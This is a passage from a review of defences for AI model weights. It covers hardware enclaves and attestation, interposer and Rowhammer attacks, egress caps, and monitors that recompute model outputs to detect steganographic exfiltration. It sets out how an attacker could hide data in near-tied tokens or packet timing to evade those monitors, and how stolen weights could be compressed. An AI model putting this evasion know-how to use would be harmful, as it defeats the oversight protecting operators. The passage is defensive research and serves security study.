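A trial that compares attacks on the full stack with attacks on a stripped one needs many attempts unless stripping has a large effect. Suppose attackers succeed 50% of the time against the full stack and 30% of the time against the stripped one. By a standard calculation that treats each attempt as independent, researchers would need about 93 attempts on each stack for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If stripping reduced the success rate to 10%, about 20 attempts on each would be enough.

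Hiring that many skilled teams would be expensive, but AI agents could repeat the attack hundreds of times. The break-in at Hugging Face suggests that agents are capable enough to make the test worthwhile. The results would apply to agents of similar ability, but less to a state's operation, which might have months to prepare and use flaws that nobody else knows about.

Zhang, Brown, Bilal and their colleagues did not run such a trial. A developer may have run one privately, since it could have its own security staff attack copies of its serving stack, but it would have reasons to keep the results secret.

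## Tests of hardware-protected serving

An operator can remove many programs from a serving machine, but the operating system has to stay, and whoever controls it can normally read the weights in memory. In a hardware enclave, the processor encrypts the memory with keys that the host's operating system never has, so the host can start or stop the enclave but can't read what is inside. This removes the host's operating system and staff from the trusted computing base, which still includes the processor, the accelerator and all the software inside the enclave.

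Researchers have measured how much this protection slows a model down, and they have also attacked it directly.

### From start-up to decrypted weights

In the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the weights stay encrypted until the enclave has proved which software it is running. The process has five steps:

1. As the machine starts, the hardware measures each layer of software, from the start-up code to the program in the enclave. A measurement is a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single bit.
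2. The hardware lists the measurements in an attestation document and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. An accelerator with its own enclave signs a similar report.
3. The enclave sends this evidence to a key management service along with a temporary public key. If the measurements match an approved list, the service encrypts the weights' decryption key with the temporary key, so that only this enclave can read the reply.
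4. The enclave decrypts the weights and encrypts them again for the trip to the accelerator, which decrypts them in its own protected area.
5. While the enclave runs, the hardware keeps breakpoints, traces and performance counters switched off.

The fifth step uses hardware to limit debugging and profiling, which an operator would otherwise do by removing the tools. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes this effect on Nvidia's B200 accelerator. Nvidia's profiler still started but stopped tracing the accelerator, and one of the usual timers could return negative values. Asad and Grunseid had to turn on a debug mode to time individual commands. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if an enclave can decrypt weights in debug mode, an attacker can probably decrypt them outside the enclave too. The key management service should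 therefore refuse to release keys to any enclave that reports this mode.

How much of the data path is encrypted depends on the hardware. In the B200's confidential mode, encryption covers the link from the processor, the command channel and the NVLink connections between accelerators. According to *CloakLM*, it does not cover InfiniBand or Ethernet traffic between racks, so an operator who spreads a model over several racks has to encrypt that traffic separately.

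As with the H100, the weights in the B200's own memory are probably unencrypted. *CloakLM* says that Blackwell, the B200's generation, protects that memory only by controlling access to it. Asad and Grunseid describe the weights there as encrypted, but their list of encrypted boundaries doesn't include that memory.

### Nvidia's minimal guest system

An enclave for AI inference is usually a whole virtual machine, so with a standard Linux guest system, shells and a package manager would be inside the enclave alongside the weights.

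Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a reference design that avoids most of this. It runs each workload in its own small virtual machine. The guest contains only a cut-down file system and a small start-up program, not a general Linux distribution. It downloads signed, encrypted images and unpacks them inside the enclave, where the host can't inspect or change them.

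Nvidia intends the design for machines that the model's owner does not control. In a separate Nvidia document on the architecture, the developer sends an encrypted model to a customer's data centre and keeps exclusive control of the weights, while the customer decides which data go in and what the system may log. An arrangement like this might have prevented the Mistral leak.

Nvidia says that under this design the host can still shut the service down, applications have to secure their own network connections, and flaws in the application remain. The description doesn't include measurements of the guest's size or results of attacks on it, so it is evidence that the plan is sensible but doesn't show how well it works.

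### Flaws inside the enclave

Attestation proves that the approved software is running. If that software has a flaw, attestation proves that the flawed version is running.

Suppose an operator approves an image containing a version of vLLM with the video-decoding flaw that its maintainers fixed in 2026. The measurements match the approved list, so the key management service releases the key. A malicious customer then sends a doctored video that exploits the flaw to run code inside the enclave, where the weights are already decrypted. The enclave also makes the break-in harder to notice, because security software on the host can't inspect it.

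This becomes more likely as the image holds more software. In *IOValve*, Lee, Drean and colleagues (2025) write that a large AI workload usually needs an operating system, accelerator drivers and libraries, a framework such as PyTorch, tools for spreading work over machines, and programs for monitoring and logging. Much of this software changes quickly, and some is closed source. They conclude that users have effectively no basis for trusting it, even when it runs inside an enclave.

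IOValve controls the machine's network connection instead of trusting its software. It runs on a separate programmable network card, which encrypts everything the machine sends and transmits packets of fixed size at fixed intervals, so hostile code on the machine can't signal to an outsider by varying its traffic. In its designers' tests, this reduced the maximum speed of batch inference with an 8-billion-weight Llama model by 1.4%. IOValve suits jobs whose results go to one trusted recipient. In a public chat service, hostile code in the inference engine could hide data in the answers sent to strangers.

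An operator therefore needs a minimal image as well as an enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also advise auditing each library left in the image, and they list unnecessary open ports, software and dependencies among the ways an attacker could take over an enclave.

### Build machines, old versions and keys

Attestation does not protect against a compromised build machine, because an attacker who changes the image before anyone approves it gets a valid measurement for hostile code.

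Pattern Labs and Anthropic propose that all parties first audit the source code, then check that the finished program matches it. The most thorough check is a reproducible build, in which the same source always produces exactly the same image. Two parties build the image separately and compare the results. An attacker would have to make the same change in both build environments to insert hostile code unnoticed. Every stage has to be reproducible, including the container image and the final packaging. If a reproducible build isn't possible, analysts can use specialised tools to compare the finished program with the source, or the parties can rely on a third party's assured build.

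A developer that serves its own models has no outside party to satisfy, but it could still use the method by having two teams build the image on unconnected machines.

The tools that build an enclave can also be a weak point. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 conference talk about developers who downloaded their enclave build tools over an unencrypted connection. An attacker on the network could have replaced the tools and compromised every enclave built with them.

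An enclave image may turn out to have a flaw after the operator has approved it. If the operator installs a new version but leaves the old version's measurement on the approved list, an attacker can start the old enclave, exploit its flaw and receive the decryption key. Operators therefore have to revoke old approvals as well as install patches. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a general-purpose loader that contains no secrets and can run different models. It would need fewer updates, so there would be fewer old versions to revoke.

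The two companies compare three places for the key management service:

- A cloud provider's own service is the most convenient, but an intruder in the developer's cloud account could edit its policy, as noted earlier.
- A service on the developer's own machines avoids this, but the developer has to build it securely and check attestation documents correctly, which is difficult.
- A service inside the enclave never lets the key leave. However, some enclaves have no permanent storage, which makes it hard to keep a key when the machine restarts.

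Pattern Labs and Anthropic say RAND's requirements for SL4 and SL5 effectively call for the third option. For especially dangerous models, they also suggest keeping the service offline except when an enclave needs to load the weights.

These warnings come from reasoning about designs, and the two companies don't estimate how often such mistakes happen. Their support for enclaves is also not independent of RAND's. Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) notes that its chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote the RAND report.

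### The cost in speed

Two teams each ran the same models with and without hardware protection. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, used a single H100 in Google's cloud. Asad and Grunseid used a machine with eight B200s. Both teams used TDX, Intel's technology for turning a virtual machine into an enclave.

| Accelerators | Model and number of weights | Conditions | Loss of throughput |
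|---|---|---|---|
| 1 H100 | Mistral-7B, 7 billion | 10 requests a second | 15.0% |
| 1 H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 30 billion | 5 requests a second | 17.5% |
| 1 B200 | Qwen3-8B, 8 billion | SGLang as shipped | 34% to 39% |
| 1 B200 | Nemotron-3-Super, 120 billion | SGLang as shipped, a model that can't overlap its steps | 1.7% to 2.8% |
| 1 B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, 72 billion | Patched SGLang, ten mixes of input and output length | Median 1.2%, worst 6.5% |
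| 4 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion | Patched SGLang, long answers | 1.5% |
| 8 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion | Patched SGLang, long answers | 2.8% and 3.6% in two tests |
| 8 B200s | Qwen3.5-397B, 397 billion | Patched SGLang, short answers | 11.1% with short inputs, 1.9% with long ones |

Wang and colleagues report higher H100 losses (17.7% and 21.1%) than the table because they divide the difference in speed by the slower speed. The table uses the normal speed, as Asad and Grunseid do. The higher figures are useful for planning because they show how much extra hardware would make up the loss. On the protected H100, users also waited 22% to 28% longer for the first token, and the larger model reached its maximum throughput at about 32 simultaneous requests instead of 40.

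The accelerator computes at almost the same speed with hardware protection on. Most of the slowdown on a single B200 comes from sending it commands, because each one crosses an encrypted channel and takes about 12 microseconds longer. In one test, vLLM sent about 185 commands for each step of generating text, which adds roughly 2.3 milliseconds to a step that normally takes 4.5. If vLLM records the commands and replays them as one, most of this delay disappears.

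The large loss for Qwen3-8B has a related cause. SGLang normally copies each finished token back to the host while the accelerator works on the next one. With protection on, the accelerator had to wait for each copy to finish. A patch that moves the copying to a separate worker let the copying and computation overlap again.

When a model runs on several accelerators, encrypting the traffic between them also takes time. This is a larger share of the total time when answers are short. MiniMax-M2.7 on eight accelerators lost about 14% of its throughput with 256-token answers. Using four accelerators instead of eight reduced the traffic and kept 94% of the throughput.

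*EnclaveX* (2026) found a similar pattern on Nvidia's H200, where the slowdown shrank as inputs and batches grew. These tests suggest that a large, well-tuned service would lose only a few per cent of its capacity, while a small or unpatched one could lose a third. The slowdown is therefore a weaker objection to enclaves than it was on older hardware and software.

Neither the H100 nor the B200 test covered a model spread over several machines, which is how an operator might serve the largest models. Asad and Grunseid work for the company Confidential.ai and may have a commercial interest in low figures, although they published both good and bad results. Neither team checked whether the protection was secure, and Wang and colleagues ran their tests with Secure Boot, which checks signatures on start-up software, switched off.

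### Attacks on the memory bus

In 2025, academic researchers published three attacks that used an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a server's memory and its motherboard. An enclave encrypts the data passing through this connection, but the researchers found ways to exploit the encrypted data.

| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The server's motherboard | The memory connection | The memory connection and control of the operating system |
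| Method | Redirects memory addresses | Records encrypted data | Records encrypted data |
| What it broke | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX, including attestation keys | Intel SGX and TDX, including attestation keys; AMD SEV-SNP |

SGX protects a single program, while TDX and SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine.

Battering RAM uses an interposer that behaves like ordinary hardware while the server starts. The attacker then flips a switch, and the interposer redirects requests for protected addresses to a location the attacker controls. The Hacker News (2025) reports that this lets the attacker corrupt encrypted memory or replay old contents, and that the attack affects systems with DDR4 memory. According to KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop the attack, the interposer costs less than 50 euros. Intel says in a notice that Battering RAM lets an attacker read and write SGX-protected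 memory.

WireTap is a passive attack. It exploits encryption that always turns the same data at the same address into the same encrypted value. An attacker can record the encrypted values that known data produce, then use this dictionary to look up secrets. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the cost of the equipment for the two attacks at $50 to $1,000.

TEE.fail extended this method to DDR5, the memory in current servers. *Poster* describes how Chuang, Seto and colleagues built the interposer for under $1,000 with second-hand parts, tweezers and a soldering iron. Earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at about $170,000. They extracted the key that an Intel processor uses to certify its attestation documents. With it they could sign a document stating that any software was running in a genuine, fully updated enclave. The forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and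 the state of permissionless TEEs* says the attack took about 15 minutes.

The researchers passed Nvidia's check without breaking its accelerator. They presented a genuine attestation from an accelerator in a different computer as their own, while running the workload with no protection.

An attacker with a forged attestation doesn't have to enter the victim's data centre to get the key that decrypts the weights. They could buy a server with the same type of processor, extract its attestation key at home, and use it to request the decryption key from the victim's key management service. If the service accepts any genuine Intel processor, it would send them the key. They would also need a network connection to the service and a copy of the encrypted weights. Lee and colleagues argue that it is reasonable for enclaves not to defend against hardware attacks, because data centres have guards,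 cameras and few staff on site, and each worker can reach only one building. Those measures don't stop an attacker from extracting a key from their own server.

An operator can prevent this by approving individual processors known to be in secure buildings, which Chuang and colleagues recommend as the stricter of two defences. The other defence is to verify that the machine is in a trusted cloud. Neither stops an insider who can attach an interposer to an approved machine.

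Intel and AMD did not treat the attacks as flaws they had to fix. SecurityWeek reports that they did not appear concerned about Battering RAM, because it requires physical access. According to the forum post, both companies also consider TEE.fail out of scope, and AMD plans no firmware update. Intel has said that it can't change the memory encryption in existing processors with an update. For SL4 and SL5, however, RAND requires enclaves that are protected against physical attack. Current server processors don't provide enough of this protection, so the building and its staff have to provide the rest.

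### Flipping bits in accelerator memory

An attacker can also damage weights without being able to read them. If a program accesses one row of memory cells rapidly and repeatedly, the electrical disturbance can change bits in neighbouring rows, an effect called Rowhammer.

Changing a single bit of a weight can greatly change its value. Many models store each weight as a 16-bit number, and in one common format five of those bits hold the exponent, which sets the number's scale. Changing the highest exponent bit of a weight of 0.01 multiplies it by 65,536, to about 655. One weight that large can distort every calculation that uses it. This helps explain how the attack on graphics processors that Guo and Tomlinson cite could substantially lower a model's accuracy.

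Newer attacks are designed to take control of the whole accelerator. *GPUBreach* (2026) uses Rowhammer to alter page tables, the records that set which program may use which part of an accelerator's memory. The attacker can then read and write any of that memory, and so can steal the weights as well as damage them. *PAGE404* (2026), which presents another attack on the isolation between programs on a GPU, cites two more Rowhammer papers from the same year's IEEE security symposium.

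The main defence is error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits so that the hardware can detect and repair most small errors. *GPUBreach* assumes that this feature is off, and reports that two cloud providers switched it off by default on the A6000 and A4000, two of Nvidia's workstation cards. Switching it on slows such cards by up to 10% and uses 6% of their memory.

The demonstration used an A6000, which predates accelerators with a confidential mode. Nvidia has said that newer generations, including Hopper (the H100's generation) and Blackwell, may be affected by Rowhammer, but *GPUBreach* leaves attacks on them to future work. The attacker also has to run code on the same accelerator as the victim. An operator who keeps other customers' programs and evaluation harnesses off the serving accelerators makes that much harder.

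### What signed weights and attestation catch

To sign weights, the owner computes a hash of the file and signs it with a private key. The engine computes the hash again when it loads the file and doesn't start if the hashes differ. Attestation checks the software in a similar way. Both checks normally run only at start-up, so they don't detect anything that happens later.

| Tampering | Signed weights | Attestation |
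|---|---|---|
| Editing the weights file in storage | Caught at loading | Missed, unless the measurements include the file |
| Changing the engine before start-up | Missed | Caught |
| Flipping bits in memory while the model runs | Missed | Missed |
| Exploiting a flaw in the running engine | Missed | Missed |
| Altering the model or engine before the owner signs or approves it | Missed | Missed |
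| Substituting an old model with a valid signature | Missed, unless the engine also checks the version | Missed, unless the measurements include the version |

The second row depends on where the check takes place. An attacker who can change the engine can remove the code that verifies the signature. An operator can protect against this by using both methods, because attestation would reveal the altered engine before it received the decryption key.

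*PAL*M* (2026) proposes using Intel's TDX and the H100 to attest properties of the model as well as the software. It assumes the attacker controls the host but excludes physical attacks such as swapping the accelerator.

The engine could detect changes to the weights during operation by rehashing them at intervals and comparing the result with the original hash. The accelerator already reads the weights constantly, so an occasional extra pass should add little overhead. This would reveal even a single flipped bit, but an attacker who controls the engine could fake the result. A separate machine could also send the model a fixed set of questions and compare the answers with earlier ones. That would catch general damage, but probably not a change that affects only rare inputs.

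### Hiding the layout of the weights

*CloakLM* protects weights in accelerator memory without an enclave, by making it hard to reconstruct them from a stolen copy of that memory. Inference engines normally place weights in long, continuous blocks of memory, roughly in the order the model uses them, so someone who copies the raw memory can work out where each layer begins and ends.

The software disrupts this pattern by loading the layers in random order, scattering their 2-megabyte pages around the accelerator's memory, and filling the idle capacity of the link to the host with meaningless traffic. The engine keeps a correct map of the pages, so the model's answers don't change.

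*CloakLM*'s assumptions are almost the opposite of an enclave's. It trusts the host's operating system, drivers and engine, and tries to stop attackers outside them, such as another customer's machine, another accelerator on the same network or a device attached to the link. An intruder who controls the serving machine can read the map or get the weights through the engine. *CloakLM* therefore adds no protection against the break-ins that removing tools and closing interfaces are meant to prevent.

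The developers tested it on Nvidia L40S accelerators with models of 8 to 30 billion weights. For the 8-billion-weight Llama model, the share of memory in continuous stretches fell from 91% to 2%. They then tried to rebuild models by copying raw accelerator memory and reordering the pieces until the model gave a known correct answer. In about eight hours, they rebuilt up to 11 gigabytes of an unprotected model but couldn't rebuild even 64 megabytes of a protected one.

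A second test simulated a device that records traffic between the host and the accelerator. Before *CloakLM* shuffled the layers, the attack copied a small image classifier perfectly. Afterward, the stolen version's accuracy fell from about 90% to 50%, no better than guessing between the classifier's two categories.

The overhead was low. Scattering the pages took about 1.5 seconds per accelerator, and the extra traffic added about 1.1 seconds of loading time per gigabyte. Text generation slowed measurably only when the software reshuffled the pages often. The extra traffic also raised the time to copy 48 gigabytes from 45 seconds to more than eight minutes, which would still be quick for a thief.

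The weakness is that all the weights are still present and unencrypted. A 64-megabyte model fills 32 pages, which can be arranged in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ orders, far too many to try. But a thief with a complete copy could look for statistical similarities between pages or compare them with a related public model, with no time limit. The developers did not test the method against these attacks. They say they aim to make theft harder, not impossible, and that determined attackers may eventually find a way around the method.

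*CloakLM* cites a 10% to 20% slowdown for enclaves as one reason to use a software method, but the B200 tests suggest that operators can now largely avoid that slowdown. The method is more useful as an addition to an enclave, because it makes the unencrypted contents of accelerator memory harder to use if someone gets past the access controls.

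## Tests of limits on what leaves the server

An intruder who has read the weights still has to send them out, so every outgoing connection is part of the attack surface. An egress limit can restrict what leaves the server even if hostile code is running inside the inference engine.

Limiting how much data leaves the server can help protect weights because they are much larger than the text a model produces. A 500-word answer takes up about 3 kilobytes, so a terabyte of weights is the size of about 330 million answers. Sending a terabyte takes 2.2 hours at one gigabit per second, 11.6 days at one megabyte per second and 3.2 years at ten kilobytes per second, by which time the stolen model would probably be out of date.

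These times apply to a single exit. Suppose an operator caps each of 10,000 servers at ten kilobytes per second, and an attacker controls all of them. Each server then sends only a ten-thousandth of the weights, and the theft takes 2.8 hours. The operator therefore has to cap the total traffic leaving the zone as well as the traffic from each server.

### How customer traffic sets the cap

The cap can't be lower than the traffic customers need. Greenblatt (2024), in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, argued that a cap's success depends mainly on how much text a model generates relative to its size. He imagined a future 100-terabyte model that writes a short book for each of 8 billion people. Compressed to 0.1 bits per token, the books would total 10 terabytes, a tenth of the model's size.

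Greenblatt, who said he was not a security expert, estimated a 25% chance that an inexpensive cap on outgoing data could force attackers to get past a data centre's physical security, and a 60% chance that compressing answers and restricting uploads would be a useful line of defence. He later found the idea somewhat less compelling because developers had moved towards smaller models. However, newer models do much of their reasoning in text that users typically don't need to receive, so less data has to leave the server.

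At current traffic levels, a cap would delay a thief less than in his example. *Text compression can help secure model weights* (2026), a blog post by a researcher who works on egress limits, estimates that OpenAI produces about a terabyte of text a day and that a frontier model takes up about a terabyte. A cap of one terabyte a day would therefore delay a thief by about one day. The traffic estimate is rough because it scales up another company's traffic by a guess at how much larger OpenAI's is. A commenter on the post suggested 1 to 10 terabytes a day for each data centre, and the same range for the size of a model.

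The cap also has to allow for busy hours. Suppose customers receive a terabyte a day on average, and the operator sets the cap at twice that. A thief could then take a terabyte in a day using only the spare capacity, while every customer still got an answer. The theft would take half as long using the full capacity, but customers would notice that the service had stopped.

Operators can lower the cap by compressing answers before they leave the zone. A language model can encode predictable text in very few bits, and a copy of the same model outside the zone can decode it. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, tested three ways of doing this:

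- They adapted the encoding model to particular subjects. According to the blog post, this reduced real chatbot conversations to 9% of their original size, compared with 18% without the adaptation. The text came back unchanged.
- They asked the model to rewrite its answers as briefly as possible. This reduced answers to mathematics and programming problems to about 3%, but changed the wording.
- They had a weaker model draft an answer and ask the stronger one ten yes-or-no questions. The replies took up less than 0.4% of the size of a full answer, but the method recovered only 7% to 72% of the difference in ability between the two models, depending on the test.

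Only the first method is close to ready for general use. At 9%, the cap could be about 11 times lower, which would raise the minimum time for a theft from one day to 11 days.

### Recomputing the model's answers

A thief can stay within any cap by hiding data in ordinary answers, a technique called steganography. A model often has several plausible next words, and a compromised server can choose among them to encode data for an accomplice posing as a customer. Karvonen (2024), in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, proposed looking for text to which a language model assigns low probability. This catches crude attempts, but an attacker can evade it by hiding data in text that reads naturally.

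The five researchers who wrote *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* check instead whether the model would really have chosen those words. Their check, which allows for an attacker in full control of the inference server, has four steps:

1. A trusted system logs every request and answer, along with the seed, a number that determines the server's random choices.
2. A separate verification server, which the attacker doesn't control, selects some of the records at random.
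3. It runs a trusted copy of the model over each request and answer, and works out which token the seed should have produced at each position.
4. It scores each token by how likely an honest server would have been to produce it.

This takes less computation than generating the answers, because the verification server can process all the tokens of a finished answer at once. The server can also check just a random sample. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) calculates that if 0.1% of records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of including at least one false record, however many records there are.

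Even when a server is leaking nothing, its output doesn't always match the recomputation. Computers round numbers after each step, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order can depend on how many requests the server is processing at once. If two candidate tokens are nearly tied, the rounding can change which one is chosen. In the researchers' experiments, this could happen at about 2% of tokens.

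The verification server has to accept these legitimate differences, so a thief could hide some data in them. The researchers calculated the maximum amount of data a thief could hide this way. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a public model with 30 billion weights, it was under 0.5% of what unrestricted output could carry. At that rate, stealing a one-terabyte model from a server that produces a terabyte of answers a day would take over 200 days instead of one.

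This result is an upper limit on how much could leak undetected, not a measured detection rate, because nobody tried to steal a model in the experiment. The paper gives two different false-alarm rates, 1% in the summary and 0.01% in the main text. If these are rates per token, a 500-token answer would produce about five false alarms at the higher rate, but only about one answer in 20 would produce any at the lower rate.

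The 200-fold slowdown is relative to a server with no check, where a thief could send complete gibberish. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* assumes that at most 10% of an answer's bits can carry hidden data. Even without the check, a thief limited to that share would need ten days, so the check would slow this thief only about 20-fold. *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification* (2026) reports that an attacker who also chooses the prompts can reduce the 200-fold slowdown to about 100-fold.

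The time also depends on how much text the service produces. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 accelerators running at full capacity could leak a terabyte in under three days despite the check. This fits the 200-day figure, because such a cluster would produce about 70 times as much text.

The most direct remedy is to make the computation exactly repeatable, so that an honest server always matches. Cankaya and colleagues note that this is already possible in many engines if the hardware, software and batch size stay the same. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has published code that removes the dependence on batch size, reportedly with little loss of speed.

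### Monitoring a continuous stream

An operator has to check answers for months without constant false alarms. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tested such checks on four public models with 3 to 32 billion weights. On honest traffic, 0.4% to 1.75% of tokens didn't match the recomputation, and 41% to 87% of answers contained at least one mismatch.

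They first raised an alarm whenever a token fell into the earlier paper's most suspicious category. This rule set off an alarm on at least 98% of honest streams within 250 answers, and it missed every attack of one of the two kinds they tried. The earlier paper left operators to decide how to combine scores and when to raise an alarm, so this tests only one way of using its method.

Their own monitor keeps a running score that starts at 1. The score rises after an answer with a mismatch that rounding is unlikely to explain, and can fall after an answer without one. The researchers set the sizes of these changes so that honest traffic doesn't raise the score on average. Ville's inequality then guarantees that the chance of honest traffic pushing the score to 200 is at most 1 in 200 (0.5%), however long the monitor runs. They allow another 0.5% for errors in measuring the honest mismatch rate,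 which limits the total chance of a false alarm to 1%.

If the attacker didn't know the seed, the monitor raised an alarm in all 1,000 simulated streams for every model, typically after 6 to 14 answers. An attacker who knew the seed could alter only the near-ties, where honest mismatches are common. The monitor still caught this attacker in every stream on Qwen3-32B at 0.026 bits per token, but on Qwen3-30B-A3B it never did so within 250 answers, even at 0.030 bits per token.

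At that second rate, a service that produces a terabyte of text a day would need about 530 days to leak a terabyte of weights. Leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,400 tokens, or 17 answers of 500 tokens each. An attacker who already had an encrypted copy of the weights, e.g. from a backup, would need only the key to read them, and a cap designed to stop terabytes from leaking wouldn't stop the key. Operators also need to protect the encrypted copies and keep keys where the inference engine can't read them.

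The server could also have hindered the attacks by not returning the probabilities of the leading candidate tokens with each answer. The attacks needed these probabilities to decode the hidden data. Anthropic's main interface doesn't offer this feature, and Google is withdrawing it from its newer models. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues warn that an attacker could still use a slower method that needs only the text of the answers.

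The test servers handled one request at a time, but production servers process many together. This batching is the most common source of rounding differences, so honest mismatches may be more frequent in production, which would make mismatches caused by an attacker harder to detect. The false-alarm guarantee holds only if the server was uncompromised when the operator measured the honest rate, and if the mix of prompts, the hardware and the software have not changed since.

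### Compressing the weights before a theft

Compression also helps a thief. Operators already compress weights to run models more cheaply, but their compressed models have to work immediately and at full speed. A thief can compress the weights further, accept a damaged copy, and repair it later with more training. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* reports compressing a small model with 1.5 billion weights to about a sixteenth of its size. After repair, the model scored 54.9% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, compared with 56.5% for the original.

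To estimate the effect on a theft, they used a simple formula:

days needed = compressed size of the weights / (daily traffic per account × accounts the thief controls × share of traffic that can carry hidden data)

The table applies it to their example model, which has 1.8 trillion weights, using their highest values for the number of accounts the thief has (200,000) and the hidden share (10%). They assume 32-fold compression.

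| What each account receives in a day | Time without compression | Time with compression |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 16 years | 188 days |
| The same plus one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The same plus 30 minutes of voice | 5.9 days | 4.4 hours |
| The same plus 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

The formula doesn't include any check on the answers. If a thief could compress a one-terabyte model 16-fold, the 200 days that recomputation provides would shrink to about 12. The thief would gain less if the operator already stores the weights in compressed form.

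Sending images, voice and video reduces the time needed to steal the weights even more than compression does, because the service has to send more data. The researchers suggest running the programs that generate them on separate machines. The servers that hold the language model's weights then need to send only text, so the operator can keep a low cap on how much data they send.

The evidence that thieves could compress a frontier model this far is limited. In a test on a 7-billion-weight model, the MMLU score fell from 70.5% to 65.5% at about 5-fold compression and to 48.5% at about 10-fold, although the researchers used much less training to repair the model. They suggest larger models may compress better and that a 70-billion-weight model might shrink 160-fold. But they based this on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, and didn't test whether the compressed large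 model still worked.

They also tested three defences that change the weights themselves:

- Training the model to be harder to compress increased the size of the compressed copy by only about 3% to 10%.
- Changing the weights at regular intervals, without changing the model's answers, is meant to stop a thief from combining pieces stolen at different times. The researchers found a way to undo much of this for a single layer, but rebuilding a whole model was much harder.
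- Hiding a watermark in the weights can show where and when a copy was stolen. Adding one took 0.1 seconds, and it survived further training.

The researchers prefer the watermark because it is cheap and effective, but they didn't test whether a thief could deliberately remove it.

### Whether the assumptions hold

The calculations assume that data can leave only where the operator measures it. A stripped-down serving environment helps most by making this assumption easier to meet. Monitoring agents, crash reporters and package managers may all need outgoing connections, and each connection needs its own limit. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* also requires every outgoing message to be a response to a logged request, and crash reports and software downloads would break that rule. Without those programs, the operator can block all outgoing traffic except responses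 to requests. The block has to be outside the server, because an intruder who controls the engine can try to open new connections. Some proposed facilities would therefore build the limit into the hardware.

A network cap doesn't prevent physical theft of the weights, and a drive that holds a terabyte fits in a pocket. Removing software from the server doesn't help much either, although the operator can disable ports for removable drives. Greenblatt still considers it a big win to force attackers to steal the weights physically.

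**No side channels.** A side channel carries information through something other than the content of a message, such as its timing. Cankaya and colleagues propose a gateway that, like IOValve's network card, releases traffic on a fixed schedule. They calculate that an attacker could still signal up to 19 bits every 10 milliseconds by varying the number of packets. At that rate, leaking a terabyte would take about 130 years, but leaking a key would take less than a second. An attacker could send much more by varying the order of packets, unless the gateway fixes the order too. Stripping the server does little to prevent this, because the engine controls when each answer is sent.

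An administrator may be able to get around the cap on outgoing data by raising it, adding a network route or copying the weights from storage. An insider has fewer ways to do this on a stripped server, but the storage system and the control plane remain. Operators can require two people to approve any change to the cap and apply similar limits wherever else they keep the weights.

**A trustworthy verification server.** Recomputing answers requires another machine with a full copy of the weights. It doesn't serve customers and can run more slowly, so an operator can remove more from it than from a production server. But if both machines install the same compromised software, the verification server may approve the attacker's answers. The researchers suggest running it in a hardware enclave, keeping it almost entirely disconnected, or using code from before the break-in.

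## Expert judgement and the designs proposed from it

Tests of enclaves and egress limits cover one defence at a time, so they don't show how well a complete serving system would withstand a large, patient attacker. Designers still rely mostly on expert judgement to assess that. Several designs published in 2026 build on judgements RAND collected for its 2024 report on model weights.

### How RAND scored the attacks

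RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security. The others were six government specialists in national security, six prominent figures from the security industry, four independent AI experts with experience at frontier developers, and two specialists in insider threats.

The researchers used these interviews and published sources to list 38 attack vectors, or ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights. The vectors range from guessing a password to a military takeover. Most are on the list because the researchers found real attacks that used them. They also included a vector if most of the experts who commented on it considered it new but likely, or if several experts knew of real cases that were not public.

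For each vector, the report gives five scores, one for each class of attacker from OC1 to OC5. A score is a rough estimate of the chance that a single operation succeeds. A score of 1 means up to 20%, 2 means 20% to 40%, and so on up to 5, which means more than 80%.

The experts first gave their own estimates. The researchers then showed them tentative scores, asked for corrections, and held workshops where the experts could discuss the scores in person. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and the researchers encouraged them to focus on scores they thought were wrong. Some gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, so the published scores roughly represent the centre of expert opinion and are not calculated averages. The researchers disregarded any claim that an attack was infeasible for a class of attacker that had already carried it out several times.

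Three assumptions affect what the scores mean:

- The victim is an average technology company with the basic protection of SL1. If a vector targets a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, the victim also has that defence.
- An attack succeeds if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if the attacker needs further steps to steal them.
- OC3 includes both crime syndicates and insiders, and its score describes whichever of them is best at the attack.

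The researchers used the scores to decide which security level should include each defence. A defence against a vector normally starts at the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 on that vector. For example, attackers below OC4 score 1 on breaking into protected hardware and OC4 attackers score 2, so defences against this attack start at SL4. The researchers then adjusted the levels in discussion with the experts.

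### Scores for attacks on serving machines

The table gives RAND's scores for 11 of the 38 vectors. The last column, which is not part of RAND's assessment, shows whether a smaller serving surface would help against each one.

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 | Would a smaller surface help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting flaws that already have a patch | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | Yes |
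| Finding and exploiting an unknown flaw | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | Yes |
| Exploiting flaws in machine-learning software | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 | Yes |
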